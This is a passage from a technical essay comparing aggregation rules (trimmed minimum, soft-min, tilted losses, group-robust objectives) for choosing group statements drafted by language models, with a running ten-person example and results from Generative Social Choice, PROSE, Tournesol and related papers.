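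Minimal aggregation requires that, for at least one group size, a sufficiently small loss to one person should not outweigh sufficiently large gains to all the others. No transitive ranking satisfies both this condition and the four above, even if it is allowed to leave some pairs unranked.

For group statements, replication invariance seems like the condition to give up. It requires a rule to treat one objector in ten the same as a hundred in a thousand. That is fair to sincere dissenters, but one low prediction is much weaker evidence of dissent than a hundred similar ones, because careless writing could explain one but probably not all hundred. Consistency across group sizes also matters little for a program that always serves groups of five.

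Fleurbaey and Tungodden's example of a rule that gives up replication invariance is the geometric Gini, which sorts the approvals and makes each person's weight a fixed fraction of the next-lower person's. With a fraction of one half, A scores 0.668, C 0.499 and B 0.426, so A, the compromise, wins. But if the group is doubled to twenty, with two copies of each person, the two copies of P10 carry three quarters of the total weight and C wins.

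Sakamoto looks for a better compromise and finds that it depends on whether "many people" means a fixed number or a fixed share of the group. A rule that lets large gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss, however big the population is, conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance or Pigou-Dalton. A rule that requires gains to a fixed share of the group avoids the conflict, as long as it gives up replication invariance. In the running example, such a rule would choose A over C if it let gains of at least 0.20 for 90% of the group outweigh one person's loss of 0.08.

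Whether a designer should want non-aggregation depends on what the approvals represent. Jones's shocks are terrible in themselves, whereas an approval of 0.02 may only mean that P10 dislikes a paragraph. If P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic, a street closure is at stake, and Scanlon's reasoning has much more force.

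## Ignoring the lowest few: the trimmed minimum in generative social choice

Leximin leaves P10 in control because it always starts from the lowest approval. The trimmed minimum starts a little higher up. It ignores the $k$ lowest predicted approvals of each statement and selects the statement whose lowest remaining approval is highest. With approvals sorted from lowest to highest, the score of statement $X$ is

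$$T_k(X)=u_{(k+1)}(X)$$

and $k=0$ gives the ordinary minimum.

| Low scores ignored | A (compromise) | B (majority's view) | C (vague) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | C |
| 1 or 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| 3 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | B |

The rule selects the compromise when it ignores only the lowest score, but it selects the majority's view when it ignores the lowest three, because those include the scores of P8 and P9, the two-person minority, as well as P10's.

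The rule drops scores separately for each statement, so someone whose score it drops for A still counts for B if $k$ others like B less. But it always drops some scores, even when everyone wrote a considered opinion. If the group were only P1 to P8, the minimum would select A, which protects P8, while ignoring the lowest score for each statement would select B.

### The generative query

A trimmed minimum is at the centre of *Generative Social Choice*, which builds group decisions out of two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query returns one person's predicted approval of one statement. A generative query takes a set of people $S$ and a whole number $r$, and asks for the statement with the highest $r$-th highest approval in that set:

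$$\mathrm{GEN}(S,r)=\arg\max_{\alpha}\ \max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha): i\in S\}$$

Here $\max_{(r)}$ means the $r$-th largest value, and $\alpha$ ranges over every possible statement, not just a fixed list of drafts. If $r$ equals $|S|$, the size of the set, this is the minimum objective. If $r$ is smaller, the query ignores the $|S|-r$ lowest approvals, so it is the trimmed minimum with $k=|S|-r$. For ten people, setting $r=9$ ignores the lowest score. With $r=1$, the query maximizes the highest approval from any one person, regardless of what the others think.

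An equivalent task is to pick the $r$ people most able to agree and write the statement that maximises the lowest approval among them. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given set of people but was poor at picking the people, and its statements did not change enough with $r$. They therefore had it rate how much each participant agreed with 50 points drawn from the participants' answers. They then applied standard clustering methods to those ratings to find people with similar views. GPT-4o wrote statements for several clusters, and the program kept the statement whose $r$-th highest approval was greatest.

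The trimmed minimum also needs predictions that are comparable between people, because applying it requires knowing who likes a statement less. In a survey on abortion, 100 participants rated five example statements on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4o predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their four other ratings. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the predictions put them in the right order 83.3% of the time. The average error over all ratings was 0.93 points. A person's other ratings give the model some information about the level of their scores, which DeepMind's training on pairs did not provide. These participants had also written for a median of 26 minutes, far longer than DeepMind's five-minute limit.

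### One outlier too many

Suppose $m$ people are careless, and write $v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots$ for the sorted approvals of everybody else. If $m\le k$ and more than $k$ careful people remain, then

$$v_{(k+1-m)}\ \le\ T_k\ \le\ v_{(k+1)}$$

The score is at its lower limit if every careless person's approval is 0, and at its upper limit if they are all 1. So $k$ careless people cannot push a statement's score below the lowest approval among the careful ones. In the running example with $k=1$, the two limits are equal because P8 and P9 have the same approvals, so P10's one-person influence is zero on every statement.

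One more outlier removes the protection completely. The rule ignores only one score, which is already P10's, so P8 could now make any of the three statements win, as P10 could under the minimum.

Ignoring the lowest score disadvantages people who object alone. If P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic, A wins no matter what P10 wrote. But C would win again if P9 were in the same position.

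Some groups that decide by consensus use a similar rule called consensus minus one, under which a single objector cannot block a proposal. If an approval below 0.5 counts as an objection, only A passes. But an objector in a meeting can usually explain the problem, and the others can amend the proposal before they overrule anyone. When a program ignores P10's score, nobody reads P10's reason. The program could at least show the group the paragraph on which each dropped score was based.

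### A number or a share

A designer can set $k$ as a number of people or as a share of the group. A number that suits ten people is too small for a thousand. Suppose each participant has a 10% chance of being careless, independently of the others, and that every careless participant gets low predicted approvals. The table shows how many of the lowest scores the rule must ignore to have at least a 95% chance of excluding every careless participant.

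| Group size | Scores to ignore | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 116 | 12% |

In a group of ten, this degree of safety requires ignoring three scores, which selects B at the expense of P8 and P9. Ignoring one score still protects them, but it covers all the careless participants only 74% of the time. The table exaggerates the difficulty, since a careless participant's predicted approvals may well be moderate. Still, in a small group it is hard to ignore enough scores without also ignoring a real minority.

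A large group can ignore a few scores more easily, but a fixed share of a large group is many people. If a town surveys 1,000 residents and ignores the lowest 15% of scores, the rule no longer protects 150 residents who share a sincere objection. Their scores would not show what they have in common, but their paragraphs might, because people who share an objection tend to mention the same problem.

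With 100 copies of everyone in the running example, any share from 10% up to just under 30% selects A. A smaller share selects C and a larger one selects B. A share therefore satisfies replication invariance, whereas a fixed number lets an objection count once enough people hold it. (Either way the result can jump when $k$ changes by one, because the rule reads a single rank instead of averaging the lowest scores, as CVaR does.)

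### Tournesol's 20th percentile

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos by how widely they would recommend them, ignores a share of the lowest scores. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the site's software, which turns each user's comparisons into scores, puts all users' scores on a common scale, and combines them for each video. The combined score approximates the 20th percentile, the level with a fifth of the users' scores below it. Tournesol chose a value below the median to favour videos that people generally consider good over videos that half the community finds excellent and the other half very bad. On the running example, a plain 20th percentile selects A.

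The actual formula adds a limit on each user's influence. Leaving out its allowance for uncertain scores, and writing $w_u$ for a user's voting right and $x_u$ for their score, a video's combined score is the value of $m$ that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_{x_u<m}w_u(m-x_u)+\frac14\sum_{x_u>m}w_u(x_u-m),\qquad L=0.1$$

Each user below $m$ pulls it down four times as hard as a user above pulls it up, so with many users $m$ settles at the 20th percentile. The main text prints the two weights the other way round, which would give the 80th percentile, but the stated purpose and the weights in the appendix's proof fit the 20th. The term $m^2/2L$ pulls the score towards zero and ensures that adding or removing a user with a voting right of 1 moves it by at most 0.1, which is about 10 points near the middle of the displayed scale from −100 to 100.

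This limit makes the formula nearly useless for a group of ten. With equal voting rights and the running example's approvals, A, B and C all score 0.125. With ten copies of each person, the pull towards zero matters less, and A wins with 0.60, against 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C. These figures only illustrate the effect, because Tournesol standardises its scores. The site had about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or roughly 11 comparisons per video, so many videos probably have too few users for the combined score to be close to a true percentile.

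A percentile alone would not stop someone with many fake accounts. Tournesol therefore assigns trust to users who have an email address at an organisation that makes fake accounts difficult to create, or whom trusted users vouch for. It caps the extra voting weight of insufficiently trusted users on each video at 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. With these settings, accounts with no trust make up less than a fifth of the total weight once the trusted weight on a video exceeds about 13.

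### Why a rule might read only one rank

The economists Louis Gevers, in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings* (1979), and Kevin Roberts, in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980), found a theoretical reason for such rules. Suppose the numbers show only who approves more than whom, so that stretching everyone's scale in the same way must not change the ranking of statements. Suppose also that this ranking depends only on people's approvals, treats everyone alike, and puts statement X above statement Y whenever everybody approves of X more. Then there is a fixed position from the bottom, which may be the lowest, the second lowest or any other, such that X ranks above Y whenever the approval at that position is higher for X.

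A group of two shows why. If each of two statements is ahead at one rank when their approvals are sorted, as with (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9), one pair of numbers lies between the other pair. A rule that uses only the order of the four numbers must treat all such cases alike. It must always favour the inner pair, which makes the lower rank decisive, or always favour the outer pair, which makes the higher rank decisive. It can't always declare a tie, because (0.1, 0.9) would then tie with both (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), although both people are better off with (0.5, 0.6) than with (0.3, 0.4).

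The theorem doesn't determine which rank to use. D'Aspremont and Gevers arrived at leximin partly by requiring that a statement better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. The trimmed minimum doesn't meet that requirement. With $k=1$, raising P10's approval of A from 0.02 to 0.50 leaves A's score at 0.60. The score can even fall when approval shifts from a better-off person to the worst-off one. If P8's approval of A falls by 0.10 and P10's rises by 0.10, A's score drops from 0.60 to 0.50.

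A rule that uses a higher rank than the lowest still needs accurate score levels. If a reward model put all of P1's scores a full point too low, P1 would be the one person ignored, P10 would be the lowest of those remaining, and C would win.

### Covering the people a statement leaves out

Fish and colleagues designed their query for a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a group. For 100 people and five statements, the first query is for the statement whose 20th-highest approval score is highest, which ignores the other 80 scores. The program then removes the 20 people who like that statement most and repeats the query for the remaining 80. A later statement may suit the people whose low scores were ignored, but there is no later round when only one statement is chosen.

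By the fifth round, 20 people remain and the statement must represent all of them, so the query uses the plain minimum again. The same thing happens in the running example if we need to choose two of the three drafts. B's fifth-highest approval is higher than A's or C's, so B is chosen first and five majority members leave the pool. The other two majority members remain with P8, P9 and P10. The lowest approvals among these five people are 0.02 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.10 for C. P10's approvals still lead to C being chosen, but C now represents five people instead of ten.

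With perfect queries, the process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement in the slate is assigned to an equal share of the group. No set of people as large as one share can then all rate their assigned statements below some level while all rating the same alternative statement at or above it. Dissenters therefore have a claim to their own statement only if there are enough of them to make up a full share.

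In the abortion study, a new sample of 100 US residents rated the five statements generated from the original participants' answers. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one gave a rating below "well". For a slate that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single prompt, the numbers were 78 and three. Much of the success may therefore come from offering five statements and matching people to them afterwards.

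The largest shared complaint against the process's slate came from five people. They gave the top rating to a statement on the other slate that would make abortion a crime in all cases, and rated their assigned statement lower. A group would have needed 20 people to claim one statement in five.

### The 2025 slate algorithm

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) reverse the query by fixing an approval level and asking for the statement that the most people approve at that level. The slate has a word budget instead of a set number of statements, and longer statements need more supporters. With $n$ people and a budget of $B$ words, a statement of $c$ words needs $\lceil cn/B\rceil$ supporters. For 80 people and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten.

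1. Put everyone in the pool and set the approval level to the maximum.
2. For each permitted length, ask for the statement that the most people in the pool would approve at this level, and count its supporters with discriminative queries.
3. If the best draft has enough supporters for its length, add it to the slate and remove the required number of people, starting with those who like it most.
4. When no draft qualifies, lower the level and try again, until the pool is empty.

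Lowering the level step by step finds the same winner as the trimmed minimum. In the running example with ten people, if a statement needs nine supporters, A qualifies first, at a level of 0.60. If it needs all ten, C qualifies first, at 0.10. Allowing statements of different lengths helps with the people left over, because a shorter statement needs fewer supporters and can qualify before the level falls far enough to include the last objector.

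The 2025 paper also proves how far errors weaken the guarantee. Let $\beta$ be the largest error in a predicted approval and $\delta$ the amount by which a generated statement may miss the requested level. Let $\gamma$ be the fraction of the possible supporters that the generated statement reaches, and $\mu$ the fraction of the permitted length that the model effectively searches. In the most thorough version of the algorithm, a group could have a valid complaint only if it were at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times the usual size and every member's assigned statement fell short by more than $2\beta+\delta$. If predictions are off by at most one point and generated statements reach 80% of the possible supporters, with no other errors, the group must be at least 25% larger than usual and the shortfall more than two points. Another theorem shows that no algorithm can improve on the $2\beta+\delta$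 term. A careless participant undermines the guarantee because $\beta$ has to cover the worst prediction for anyone.

Boehmer and colleagues implemented the algorithm with GPT-4o and named it PROSE. They found that language models rate short, generic statements too favourably. This bias would help a statement like C under any formula. PROSE therefore uses one score for agreement and another for how much of the person's detail the statement contains, and subtracts up to one point for missing detail.

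### Results on drug reviews and a town consultation

The tests used three sets of 80 patient reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about an obesity drug, and the comments of 41 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Two baselines were single prompts to GPT-4o, one with the participants' texts and one without. Another grouped similar participants and wrote a statement for each group. The last was a version of PROSE that chose five statements of any length, as the 2023 process did. The table gives the average approval of assigned statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The number in brackets is the percentage of 100 sampled alternative statements that revealed a violation of balanced justified representation.

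| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
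| One prompt without texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE has the highest average in every column, and 14 of its 16 leads are statistically significant at the 5% level. The two exceptions are on the obesity drug, where a prompt without reviews came close. The 25th percentile of approval was 3.00 to 3.12 for PROSE and 2.00 to 2.80 for the baselines. That suggests PROSE serves minorities better, but the bottom quarter is 20 of the 80 participants, so this is a weak measure of how the worst-off few fared.

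GPT-4o, not people, supplied the approvals for these slates, using a different prompt that made it reason before scoring. Boehmer and colleagues checked the predictions against the votes of 51 Polis users. Both prompts gave higher average scores to the comments a person had voted for than to those they had voted against in 84% of cases. For about one person in six, then, the comments they had voted for scored no higher on average. The violation test may also have favoured PROSE, because the alternative statements came from PROSE's drafts.

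The version limited to five statements did worse, although its slates were two to three times as long, and it typically left some people with a statement they barely agreed with. PROSE can give small groups short statements, but its slates are fragmented. On the evenly rated birth control reviews, it produced 14 statements, two of which say in almost the same words that the pill works well once the initial side effects pass. Short statements are chosen early, at high approval levels, and take away supporters that a longer shared statement would have needed later.

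The last of the 14 is a single word, "Disappointing." With a budget of two words per person, it represents one reviewer, and readers learn nothing about what went wrong. The Bowling Green budget was four words per person, which would be just enough for the resident who cannot walk to the clinic to write "exempt disabled residents' cars".

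## Soft-min: weighting low approvals heavily without letting one decide

The trimmed minimum protects P8 and P9, the two-person minority, only if the designer guesses correctly how many scores to drop. A soft-min drops none. It averages everybody's approvals, but a person's weight grows smoothly as their approval falls:

$$S_k(X)=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-k\,u_i(X)}\right)$$

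The parameter $k>0$ sets how steeply the weights rise as approval falls. When $k$ is close to 0, $e^{-ku}$ is close to $1-ku$ and the formula reduces to the mean. For slightly larger $k$, the score is roughly the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance, so a statement loses points for uneven approval. As $k$ grows, the lowest approval dominates the sum and the score approaches the minimum. The score always lies between the lowest approval and $\ln(n)/k$ above it.

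| $k$ | A (compromise) | B (majority's view) | C (vague) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.370 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 0.368 | B |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.365 | 0.340 | A |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.214 | C |
| Infinite (the minimum) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | C |

The compromise wins for every $k$ between about 0.63 and 7.6.

If person $i$'s approval rises slightly, the score rises by that amount times the person's weight:

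$$w_i=\frac{e^{-k u_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{-k u_j}}$$

On statement A with $k=5$, P10 has a weight of 0.80, P8 and P9 have 0.044 each, and each majority member has 0.016. A still wins despite P10's much larger weight, because C would raise P10's approval by only 0.08 and lower everyone else's by at least 0.20.

### One-person influence

Suppose everyone approves of a statement at 1, which gives it a score of 1. If one person drops to 0, the sum becomes $(n-1)e^{-k}+1$, and the score falls by

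$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{e^{k}-1}{n}\right)$$

This is the one-person influence. No other starting point gives a larger fall, because lower approvals from the other people add to the sum and reduce the one person's share of it. Setting the expression equal to one half gives $k=2\ln(n-1)$.

| Group size | Influence at $k=5$ | $k$ at which influence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
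| 100 | 0.18 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 13.8 |

Under the minimum, the influence would be 1 in every row. In the running example, where the other nine people are less than fully content, P10's influence on A at $k=5$ is 0.33, compared with 0.60 under the minimum and 0.10 under the mean.

An influence of 0.33 is still enough to change the winner. With P10's approval of A at 0.02, raising their approval of B from 0.04 to 0.22 would make B win. Making C win is much harder because P10's approval would have to be above 0.92 for C and practically zero for A, which a carelessly written paragraph is unlikely to produce.

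### Kolm-Pollak and Atkinson

Economists use both this formula and the power means of the isoelastic family to measure inequality. They interpret the result as an equally distributed equivalent, the level that would give the same score if everybody had it. At $k=5$, for example, statement A scores the same as a statement that all ten people rate 0.436. The exponential form is called the Kolm-Pollak equivalent, and the power mean is called the Atkinson equivalent. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) traces the underlying inequality indices to Serge-Christophe Kolm (1976) and Anthony Atkinson (1970).

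The Atkinson equivalent is scale invariant, so doubling everyone's approvals doubles the score (*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, 2024). The Kolm-Pollak equivalent is translation invariant, so adding 0.1 to everyone's approvals adds 0.1 to the score.

They also differ near zero, where the exponential form is much safer. A power mean with an inequality aversion of 1 or more falls to zero as soon as one approval does. With an aversion of 2, which gives the harmonic mean, P10's approval of 0.02 pulls A's score down to 0.161 and C wins. Below 1, the score no longer collapses but remains very sensitive to tiny approvals. With an aversion of 0.5, A wins, but B overtakes it once P10's approval of A falls below 0.0114. The soft-min's weights add up to 1, so an error of 0.01 in one person's approval can never move the score by more than 0.01. If P10's approval of A falls to zero, A's score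 at $k=5$ drops from 0.436 to 0.419 and A still wins, with no need to add a constant to the formula to prevent a collapse.

### Units, levels and group size

The drawback of this safety is that the effect of $k$ depends on the units. The range from 0 to 1 corresponds to six points on a seven-point scale, so $k=5$ on the first scale matches $k=0.83$ on the second. Using $k=5$ with seven-point ratings would be equivalent to using $k=30$ on the 0-to-1 scale, which selects C. Blair and Larson use log-likelihoods, where one unusual term can lower a participant's score by more than 12 units, so even $k=1$ is close to taking the minimum.

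The level of each person's scores matters too. If a reward model puts all of P10's approvals 0.24 too low, C wins at $k=5$, even though P10's preferences among the three statements haven't changed. Models like DeepMind's don't determine this level, because they learn only from comparisons between pairs of statements.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, face the same gap when they use a power mean to combine several reward functions, for goals such as safety and helpfulness. They assume a known baseline model and require each reward to have the same average on that model's answers. A group-statement system could similarly shift each participant's scores so that everyone has the same average over the drafts. In the running example, A would then win even under the plain minimum. But the shift also removes the information that P10 dislikes all three statements, which an egalitarian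 rule is supposed to use.

The influence of objectors depends on their share of the group. If ten people with the same approvals replace each of P1 to P9 and P10 remains alone, A keeps winning until $k$ reaches about 12.9 instead of 7.6. A larger group can therefore use a larger $k$ without letting a lone outlier decide. If ten copies replace P10 as well, the limit returns to 7.6, because copying everybody leaves the average inside the logarithm unchanged. At a fixed $k$, one objector in a thousand has little effect, while a hundred in a thousand have the same effect as one in ten.

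The soft-min meets three of the conditions in Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma, those on transfers, replication and unanimous improvement. It must therefore violate the fourth, which prevents any number of small losses from outweighing a large gain for the worst-off person. At $k=5$, raising P10's approval of A from 0.02 to 0.22 outweighs a loss of 0.01 each for 609 majority members, but not for 610. Under the mean, 21 such losses would outweigh the same gain.

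### Who should set the parameter

The value of $k$ determines how many satisfied people's small losses one unhappy person's small gain can outweigh. If two people's approvals are half the scale apart, the less satisfied person counts $e^{k/2}$ times as much, which is 1.3 times at $k=0.5$, 12 times at $k=5$ and 22,000 times at $k=20$. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) applies Atkinson's measure to the regret that a policy causes, and interprets the measure's parameter as the policymaker's aversion to inequality. If a town will publish the statement as its residents' view, the council or the residents have a better claim to choose $k$ than the engineer who installs the software.

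Residents could help choose $k$ without seeing the formula. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* examines what sacrifice a society may impose on one person to benefit one or two others. A council could ask residents a similar question and calculate $k$ from their answers. If they think that someone halfway down the scale should count twelve times as much as someone at the top, $k$ is about 5. The council could also check how much influence one person would have with the expected number of participants, and lower $k$ if that seems too high.

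Whoever decides should do so before the system scores any drafts. In the running example, an operator who already knows the scores could make any of the three statements win and describe the choice as technical tuning.

A system could test several values of $k$ by showing people the statements selected under each and comparing their ratings. This would show how much average approval is lost for each gain to the least satisfied, but not which trade is fair, so testing alone cannot settle the value. Such a test would probably also need a large sample, since even the mean and the minimum gave similar results in DeepMind's comparison.

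### Tilted losses in machine learning

Machine learning offers the most direct evidence on how the exponential formula treats outliers. A model normally learns by minimising its average loss, where the loss measures how badly it does on one training example. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replaced that average with

$$\widetilde R(t)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{t f_i}\right)$$

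where $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. If the loss is a person's approval with a minus sign, and $t=k$, this is the soft-min with a minus sign, so minimising one maximises the other.

The formula was not new. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), Li, Beirami and colleagues describe its earlier uses in statistics, information theory and optimisation. In optimisation, Kort and Bertsekas used it in 1972 to smooth a maximum. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) links it to the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972.

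Li and colleagues' contribution was to use the tilt in both directions. A positive tilt gives more weight to examples with large losses, as a soft-min does for people with low approvals. A negative tilt gives those examples less weight, which makes the model robust to bad data.

They tested a tilt of −2 on deliberately corrupted data. In one experiment, a model predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after they replaced some of the training values with random numbers. In another, a model classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, some of which had random labels. The table compares ordinary training, tilted training and training with the corrupted examples removed.

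| Share of data corrupted | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds, prediction error: ordinary | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Compounds, prediction error: tilt of −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Compounds, prediction error: corrupted data removed | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Photographs, accuracy: ordinary | 0.775 | 0.719 | 0.284 |
| Photographs, accuracy: tilt of −2 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.455 |
| Photographs, accuracy: corrupted data removed | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

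With 20% or 40% bad data in the compounds, the negative tilt did almost as well as removing the bad data. On the photographs with 20% bad data, a specialised method did slightly better than the tilt (0.805).

A third experiment resembles the problem of careless participants. Li and colleagues simulated 100 people labelling photographs, of whom 20 were always right and 80 "spammers" answered at random. They applied the negative tilt to each person's total loss. The model reached an accuracy of 0.825, as high as if they had deleted all the spammers, while an earlier method designed for such data reached 0.777.

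However, photographs have correct labels and the spammers' errors were random, so only the 20 reliable people agreed with each other. A system that writes group statements has no correct answer to compare P10 with. Li and colleagues also warn that their method may fit noise that is large and has a pattern. Dozens of similar paragraphs from the same chatbot could have such a pattern.

Positive tilts helped the worst-off group. Li and colleagues compressed data about credit-card customers and measured how much information the compression lost for more-educated and less-educated customers. A tilt of 200 made the two groups' losses almost equal, and a tilt of 10 narrowed the gap less.

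For one standard class of models, they prove that raising a positive tilt never increases the worst loss and never reduces the average loss. The guarantee about the worst loss does not hold when choosing among finished drafts. In the running example, as $k$ rises, the lowest approval of the winning statement falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then rises to 0.10. It falls to 0.02 because the new winner gains so much approval from P8 and P9 that it outweighs the loss from P10, whose approval was already the lowest.

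(A system that uses the soft-min to train a model, instead of only to pick a draft, has another reason to avoid a large $k$. Li and colleagues show that the curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to a large positive tilt, which forces training to take smaller steps.)

### Why one tilt cannot do both

A tilt weights people only by their scores. P8, P9 and P10 all have low approvals of B, so any tilt that gives more weight to the two sincere objectors, P8 and P9, gives even more to P10, and any tilt that makes P10's weight negligible also reduces theirs. With $k=-5$ in the soft-min formula, P10's weight on B falls to 0.15%, but P8 and P9 together have only 0.67%, and B wins easily.

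Li and colleagues ran an experiment whose results show this conflict. They took an HIV-1 dataset and made one of its two classes rare, with one example for every 20 of the other. In one version they also shuffled 30% of the labels. One of the methods they compared, robustly regularised risk, trains for the worst case over a set of reweightings of the data.

| Method | Clean labels: rare class | Clean labels: overall | 30% shuffled: rare class | 30% shuffled: overall |
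|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.503 | 0.888 | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| Worst case over reweightings | 0.622 | 0.906 | 0.051 | 0.792 |
| Two-level tilt | 0.836 | 0.921 | 0.778 | 0.900 |

Training for the worst case helped the rare class when the labels were clean but hurt it badly when some were wrong, probably because mislabeled examples also have large losses and the method focused on them.

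The two-level tilt in the last row separates the two jobs. For groups $g$ of size $|g|$, with an inner tilt $\tau$ and an outer tilt $t$, it is

$$\widetilde J(t,\tau)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}|g|\,e^{t\widetilde R_g(\tau)}\right),\qquad \widetilde R_g(\tau)=\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau f_i}\right)$$

In the HIV experiment, an inner tilt of −2 gave less weight to unusual examples within each class, and an outer tilt of 50 gave more weight to the class with worse performance.

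We can do the same in the running example by putting P1 to P7 in one group and P8 to P10 in the other. With an inner tilt of −2, the smaller group's combined approval is 0.470 for A, 0.152 for B and 0.319 for C. A soft-min over the two groups then selects A, even at $k=20$, where the soft-min over individuals selects C.

If P10 forms a separate group, the inner tilt cannot reduce P10's weight, and C wins again at $k=20$. The method therefore needs a grouping that puts careless people together with attentive ones and keeps real minorities separate. Polis has the same requirement. The inner tilt also works against anyone who dissents within their group. If P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic, the tilt for statement A reduces P10's weight within the smaller group from a third to 14%.

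### Mixing the average with the worst case

Two methods for training language models on human preferences also use a softened worst-case rule. The first protects groups of people and the second combinations of goals, so neither has been used to test how one participant can affect a group statement.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a model on pairs of answers from several groups. Their main objective is to minimise the largest group loss. They give each group a weight and multiply it by an exponential of the group's latest loss, so groups with higher losses count more in later steps.

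They tried this on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer to a question as its preferred one. Compared with the ordinary version of the same training method, the robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries.

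Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group may be too conservative and harm average performance. In an appendix they therefore propose a mixture:

$$L_\chi=(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss for group $g$, the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. The paper leaves tuning $\chi$ to future work.

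The mixture would be a poor replacement for the soft-min if a designer applied it to individual participants, even though it looks like a simpler version. The score would be $(1-\chi)$ times the mean approval plus $\chi$ times the minimum. In the running example, it selects B up to $\chi=0.85$ and C above that. It never selects A, because B has both a higher mean and a higher minimum. The objections of P8 and P9 affect the mixture's score only through the mean, where the majority's enthusiasm outweighs them. The soft-min gives their low approvals extra weight even when neither is the lowest.

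The mixture's one-person influence is $(1-\chi)/n+\chi$. With $\chi=0.5$, this is 0.55 in a group of ten, the same as for the soft-min at $k=5$. In a group of a thousand, one person's influence is still 0.50 under the mixture, compared with 0.03 under the soft-min. This is not a big problem with five countries, because each country's loss is averaged over hundreds of survey questions.

### An adversary with a clamp

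Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, soften the worst case differently. Their model, MAESTRO, takes instructions such as "be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and should do well under any such weighting. The training program must select which weightings to train the model on.

MAESTRO leaves this to an adversary that shifts training towards the weightings the model currently performs worst on. The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that add up to 100%, and cannot choose a single weighting directly. The program limits each of the distribution's parameters to between 0.001 and 100. Large parameters concentrate the draws around one weighting, so the upper limit keeps some of the training spread over nearby weightings.

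The clamp keeps the objective above the pure minimum. For $M$ goals, and limits $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ on the parameters, Lee and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

$$L\left(\sqrt{\frac{M}{\alpha_{\max}+1}}+\frac{2M\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}}\right)$$

where $L$ bounds how quickly the model's reward changes as the weighting changes. With two goals and their limits, this is about $0.14L$. Halving it would require raising the upper limit roughly fourfold. The lower limit hardly affects the gap and serves to keep the adversary's estimates stable.

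In tests on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions, MAESTRO's reward under its worst-served weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the best rival method. For humour and helpfulness, it was 1.084, compared with 0.665. On summarising Reddit posts, MAESTRO came fourth of five on the same measure. Lee and colleagues explain that the two goals hardly conflict in that task, so there are few poorly served weightings for the adversary to find.

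The ablation compares the adversary with three fixed distributions, so it doesn't isolate the clamp's effect. The clamp also relies on nearby weightings, such as 80/20 and 75/25, having similar answers, so that practice on one helps with the other. Groups of people lack this feature, so P10 has no such neighbours unless the designer decides which participants resemble one another.

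## CVaR over participants: averaging the least approving fraction

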